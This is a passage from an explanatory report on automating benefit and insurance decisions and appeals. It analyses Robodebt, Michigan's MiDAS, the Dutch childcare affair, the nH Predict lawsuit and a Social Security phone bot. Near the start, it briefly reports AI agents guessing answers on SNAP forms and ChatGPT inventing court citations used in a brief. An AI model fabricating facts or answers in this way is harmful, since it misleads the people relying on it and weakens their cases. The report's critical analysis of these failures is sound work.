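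Appeal letters written with AI can also weaken a good case. The agents in Propel's test guessed answers on SNAP forms. A drafting tool that guessed at a patient's medical history would give the insurer something to refute. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief in which lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

AI could overload the offices that hear appeals by making appeals easier to write. Published insurance figures don't include how people wrote their appeals, so they can't be used to work out how much of the rise in Medicare Advantage appeals since 2019 is due to AI.

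A modest increase in cases can still cause long delays. Suppose a tribunal receives and decides 1,000 cases a month, and AI tools raise the number it receives to 1,200 while it still decides 1,000. After a year, it has 2,400 undecided cases and a new applicant waits almost two and a half months longer. Some of the extra cases will come from people who were wrongly refused and would otherwise have given up.

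### Machines that hear appeals

One response is to automate decisions on appeals as well. Speed matters to someone waiting for housing or treatment, and Appeals Centre Europe's human-led process takes 65 days on average. A machine can also apply the same standard to every appeal and check each one for a missed deadline or a wrong calculation.

Shi and DiFranzo warn that a reviewing system can share the blind spots of the system it checks if both use the same model, evidence and instructions. Suppose 100 refusals are wrong, 60 because the payroll data is out of date and 40 because the agent misread a correct record. A reviewing system that reads the same payroll data and catches 90% of the misreadings would correct 36 refusals. Using a different model might raise that to 40, but Duarte's refusal is one of the 60 based on out-of-date data, so reading her new payslip would help her more than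 changing the model.

A human reviewer would need the payslip too, but could also act on an objection that the system was not designed to consider. Shi and DiFranzo want organisations to state who or what does the checking, what evidence it uses, how that evidence differs from the basis for the original decision, and what happens if the check fails. They don't ask for a human in every case.

European law already limits automated decisions on appeals in some areas. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and may not decide them solely by automated means. The 165 million challenges in the law's first two years average about 226,000 a day. Reviewing each by hand for five minutes would take roughly 3,300 full-time staff across all the platforms, which is expensive but possible for companies of this size. The EU's payment reform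 will also require payment companies to give customers access to human support, because reliance on chatbots had made it harder for people to resolve disputes, according to DLA Piper (2026).

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator, starting with construction disputes that need no oral hearing. The AI drafts the decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it becomes final. Unlike construction companies, which usually have lawyers and can argue about what a document means, a benefits claimant may first need someone to ask her which document is missing.

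An agency could get much of the speed with less risk by letting the system grant appeals but not reject them. If Duarte's payslip clearly shows an income below the limit, the system could reverse the refusal the same day. Unclear cases and likely rejections would go to an official. The agency would make some wrong payments, which it could measure by checking a random sample of the appeals the system granted.

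## Case reports of automated decisions that people could not correct

Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands used automated systems to help accuse people of owing the state money. Inquiries, audits and court files describe what happened when the accusations were wrong. None of these systems was an AI agent. A lawsuit over nH Predict, a forecasting tool in US health insurance, is still undecided. The best-documented recent case of a bot in a public service is the US Social Security Administration's phone line.

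### A year's income divided by 26

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax records usually give a total for a longer period. The Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight, a method called income averaging.

Suppose Teresa Duarte lived in Australia, earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost her job. For the other 13 fortnights she truthfully reported no income and received an invented benefit of $500, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150. Averaging puts her income at $1,000 in all 26 fortnights, so the system calculates an overpayment of

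$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 150) = \$5{,}525$$

although she owes nothing. Averaging is safe for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings are not steady. As with the old wage figure in Duarte's housing claim, the money is real but the dates are wrong.

The government asked people to confirm or correct their income, usually online, and used the average if they did not. People needed payslips or bank statements to disprove a debt. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry. Staff could recalculate a debt when evidence arrived, but they no longer had to get evidence from the employer first.

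Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the scheme's unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The government wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 of them, or about A$2,000 each (The New Daily, 2023). It could take the money from benefits and tax refunds, so a repayment doesn't mean the person accepted the debt.

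People could ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal. Numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued until 2019. These first-level decisions were private. The department could have appealed to a higher level, where the ruling would have been public, but it did not appeal and kept averaging other people's incomes.

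In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful. It also announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero all debts based on averaging, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

### Fraud findings without an official

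Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system, MiDAS, decide whether people had committed fraud. The system ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and reopened cases from as early as 2007. The agency has acknowledged that it falsely accused about 20,000 people in that time, according to Government Technology.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described the process as the plaintiffs alleged it worked. When an employer's records disagreed with a worker's, MiDAS sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. It often sent the form to an online account that the worker had stopped using after finding a job. If the worker didn't reply, MiDAS classified the case as fraud. It also sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, a smaller-scale version of the Australian error.

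FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The state unemployment agency's contingent fund, mostly fines from fraud claims, grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases and that the state found errors in 93% of those it had reviewed by then. That 93% is the best-known figure from Michigan, but it excludes about 28,000 further findings that had involved some human work. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 47.5% of the findings in this second group that it reviewed in early 2017. If that share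 held for all 28,000, about 13,000 more findings were wrong, and the error rate for both groups together was roughly two thirds.

The human work may have prevented some errors, but the agency didn't randomly assign cases to people or the computer, so the difference between the two error rates doesn't measure how many. An error rate near one half is also poor for a process that involves people.

The results of appeals were an early and fairly accurate sign of how often the system was wrong. The state auditor found that reviewers had affirmed fraud in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Overturn rates usually exaggerate error rates, but in Michigan the 92% overturn rate was close to the 93% error rate because nearly everyone whom the computer accused by itself had a good case. The auditor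 also found that inadequate notices in 2014 had kept people from appealing in time.

The agency began requiring staff to review fraud findings in 2015, after months of press coverage and shortly before the auditor reported. But the people affected waited nearly nine years for a compensation settlement, according to the University of Michigan (2024). In December 2023 the agency was still promising to replace its "antiquated" computer system (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023).

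### Repaying everything

People and a harsh rule caused much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which is often called an algorithm scandal. From 2013 the tax office used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check, and a foreign nationality raised the risk score. Officials then decided whether to stop the benefit.

Under the tax office's reading of the law, a parent who could not prove part of the childcare costs lost the whole benefit. If Duarte had received €10,000 and failed to document €200 of her own contribution, she could have owed the full €10,000. A model that selected applications fairly would have spread this harm more evenly but would not have removed it.

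The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents between 2004 and 2019, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Parents lost their childcare allowance without being told why (NL Times, 2020). In a House of Representatives debate, a member of the 2024 inquiry mentioned letters that demanded €125,000 within a short time.

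Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whose repayments of €1,500 a month were more than the mother earned. Fines raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000. The authorities took their two daughters into care. The article reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, but that total doesn't show how many removals the debts caused. Of the 722 families who had asked for help by early 2024, 23 had their children back at home.

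Parents could object and go to court, but the highest administrative court backed the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The National Ombudsman criticised the tax office in 2017, and journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing for documents. In 2020 a parliamentary committee found that ministers, officials, parliament and judges had all played a part, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned a month later.

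### nH Predict: allegations and rulings

nH Predict compares a patient in a skilled nursing facility with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long she will stay. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth began using it for the insurer's Medicare Advantage members in July 2019. Patients and families sued in November 2023. No court has found that the tool denied anyone care.

| Question | The patients allege | UnitedHealth's answer | Position in court |
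|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to end coverage? | The tool, in place of doctors | Only doctors deny coverage, and they don't rely on the tool | Undecided |
| Can staff depart from the estimate? | They risked dismissal if they did | Care coordinators schedule reviews using their own clinical judgement | Undecided |
| Do appeals work? | Patients who won soon received another denial | The company denies this | The judge assumed it was true only to decide whether the case could go ahead |

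UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors. According to the memorandum, the coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule checks on whether a patient still needs the facility.

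A tool that only sets review dates can still affect coverage. If it predicts a 17-day stay, a coordinator may ask on day 17 whether the patient should leave, and a doctor who has never seen the forecast may then say yes. The memorandum also states that coordinators have not used the tool for any part of admission reviews since May 2023, which implies that they did before. This fits a 2022 company presentation in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), which describes a coordinator using nH Predict to determine the best placement for a patient still in hospital.

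According to the same Senate report, UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, while its overall refusal rate barely changed. The timing suggests that nH Predict may have contributed, but the rise can't be attributed to it because the company had also brought in naviHealth and several other automated tools. In December 2022 a company working group explored predicting which refusals patients would appeal. An insurer could use such predictions to correct weak refusals early, or to refuse people who were unlikely to object.

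A patient whose coverage is ending receives a standard notice. She gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals, so she has to decide whether to appeal before she knows the full reasons. The first two levels of appeal go to an independent organisation, the third to an administrative law judge and the fourth to a federal appeals council. None of the patients in the lawsuit completed all four, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

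People must normally finish such appeals before they sue. The judge waived this requirement partly because the plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial after each successful appeal and paid the few claims that reached the last stages. If both allegations are true, a high overturn rate would not be reassuring. A patient with a 90% chance of winning each appeal has only a 59% chance of winning five in a row ($0.9^5$), and she may have to pay for her care while she waits.

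The patients also allege that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. The nearest official figure is for refusals to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the refusals that were appealed, according to a letter from two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). Most of the lawsuit, however, is about patients who were already in these facilities. The senators asked the company how many of those patients received notices ending their coverage, how many appealed and won, and how many of those who won then received another notice.

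The judge dismissed most of the claims in 2025. The remaining ones depend on whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to replace doctors, and what the company's internal AI review board discussed (*Order*, 2026). The company must also name the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients. It can withhold the tool's source code, data and rules, so the patients may learn how staff used the forecasts but will find it hard to test them.

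The court later moved the deadline for these documents to 29 April (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). *Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the magistrate judge's timetable from May, sets a trial-ready date of December 2027. That date may change because the judge asked both sides in September to propose new deadlines. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the main allegations and points out that the court has not certified a class. Three patients who were suing in their own names in February 2025 are now represented by their estates.

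### A phone bot at Social Security

In 2025 John McGing called the US Social Security Administration for his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later claw back. An automated phone agent took the call, and he couldn't reach a human, according to *Glitchy Social Security chatbot faces backlash* (Tahir, 2025). *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* (KFF Health News) reports that, according to former officials, the agency had tested the bot under President Biden and shelved it. It is unclear whether the bot uses a language model.

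McGing had no decision to appeal. He was trying to avoid the kind of debt that Australians had to disprove years later, and a short conversation with an official might have been enough to prevent it.

The Social Security Administration's phone bot handled nearly 41% of calls in July 2025. That figure doesn't show how many callers got an answer, because callers who hang up in frustration may be counted the same way as satisfied ones. The agency's published average "speed of answer" was 13.3 minutes in June 2025, but people who stayed on hold for an employee waited 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025).

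Both numbers can be correct. If a fifth of callers hold for 64.5 minutes and the agency counts everyone else as answered at once, the average is 12.9 minutes. AARP quotes an expert who explains that the measure leaves out the time people wait for a callback, which about three quarters of callers choose. The Social Security Administration's news release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, stresses that the auditors found the agency's published figures accurate.

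### The cases side by side

| Case | What the system did | People affected | Notice | Proof demanded | Appeal | What staff could override | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged income and calculated debts | Over 400,000 | A request to confirm income, usually online | Payslips or bank statements, often years old | Internal review, then a tribunal | A debt, once evidence arrived | A court case, then a class action |
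| Michigan | Found fraud | About 20,000 wrongly accused by the computer alone | Often a message in an unused online account | Answers to a questionnaire within ten days | Yes, but many people learned too late | Nothing before the finding, until 2015 | An audit, press coverage and lawsuits |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Chose applications for checking | Tens of thousands of parents | A repayment demand, often without reasons | Full records of childcare costs | Objection, then the courts | The selection, but they applied the all-or-nothing rule | Journalists, members of parliament and, late on, a court |
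| nH Predict | Estimated length of stay; its role in denials is disputed | Unknown | A standard notice, with details only after an appeal | Medical evidence of need | Four levels | Disputed | Nothing yet |
| Social Security bot | Answered phone calls | Nearly 41% of calls in July 2025 | None | None | No decision to appeal | Unclear | An audit examined the phone figures |

### Whether people used the appeals they had

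All four systems that affected money or care had a formal appeal. Dutch parents went to court but lost because judges accepted the rule they were challenging. Australians won at the tribunal, but their wins did not stop the scheme. The American patients all appealed, but they had also sued their insurer, so they were probably more persistent than most. The common belief that hardly anyone appealed fits Michigan best, where poor notices made people miss the deadline.

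None of these accounts includes both the number of appeals and the number of decisions that people could have appealed, so nobody can calculate an appeal rate from them. The official figures for Medicare Advantage are better evidence that most people don't appeal.

### Who got the systems changed

Courts, auditors, journalists and politicians forced most of the changes, but individual challenges contributed too. Amato was one person disputing one debt, but she had legal aid lawyers and a public court heard her case. Michigan's auditor could report a 92% overturn rate only because some people had appealed. The nH Predict lawsuit also depends on patients who kept their notices and challenged them.

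The Australian and Michigan agencies received these warnings but did not have to act on them in anyone else's case. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that the royal commission recommended a new legal framework for automation in government, with a clear path for review. Such a path is necessary, but Robodebt already had one. An agency would also need a duty to publish the reasons for reversals and to suspend any rule that reviewers keep rejecting.

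Random checks, like those some states run on Medicaid denials, would have exposed Michigan's fault quickly. With a 93% error rate, about 19 in a sample of 20 fully automated fraud findings would have been wrong. Two officials could have checked the sample in a few days.

### Failures that become public

These cases can't show how often automated decisions go wrong, because royal commissions and similar inquiries investigate systems that have failed. They also overrepresent faults corrected by outsiders, because an agency that notices a fault and fixes it within a week doesn't prompt an inquiry. Allegheny County's faulty child welfare scores, which call workers often overrode, are known mainly because researchers studied them.

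The sources have their own biases. Investigators in an inquiry already know how the decisions turned out, and court filings present one side's case. Michigan paid people under a settlement, without a trial to establish exactly what went wrong.

Fixed rules may also be easier to challenge than AI agents. Averaging produced the same error for everyone with uneven earnings, so one concession in court undermined hundreds of thousands of debts. An agent might misdate one applicant's wages and record a relative's help as income for the next, and the two would struggle to prove a common fault in a class action. But an agent that read Duarte's file might find that she lost her job halfway through the year and request a payslip before calculating any debt.
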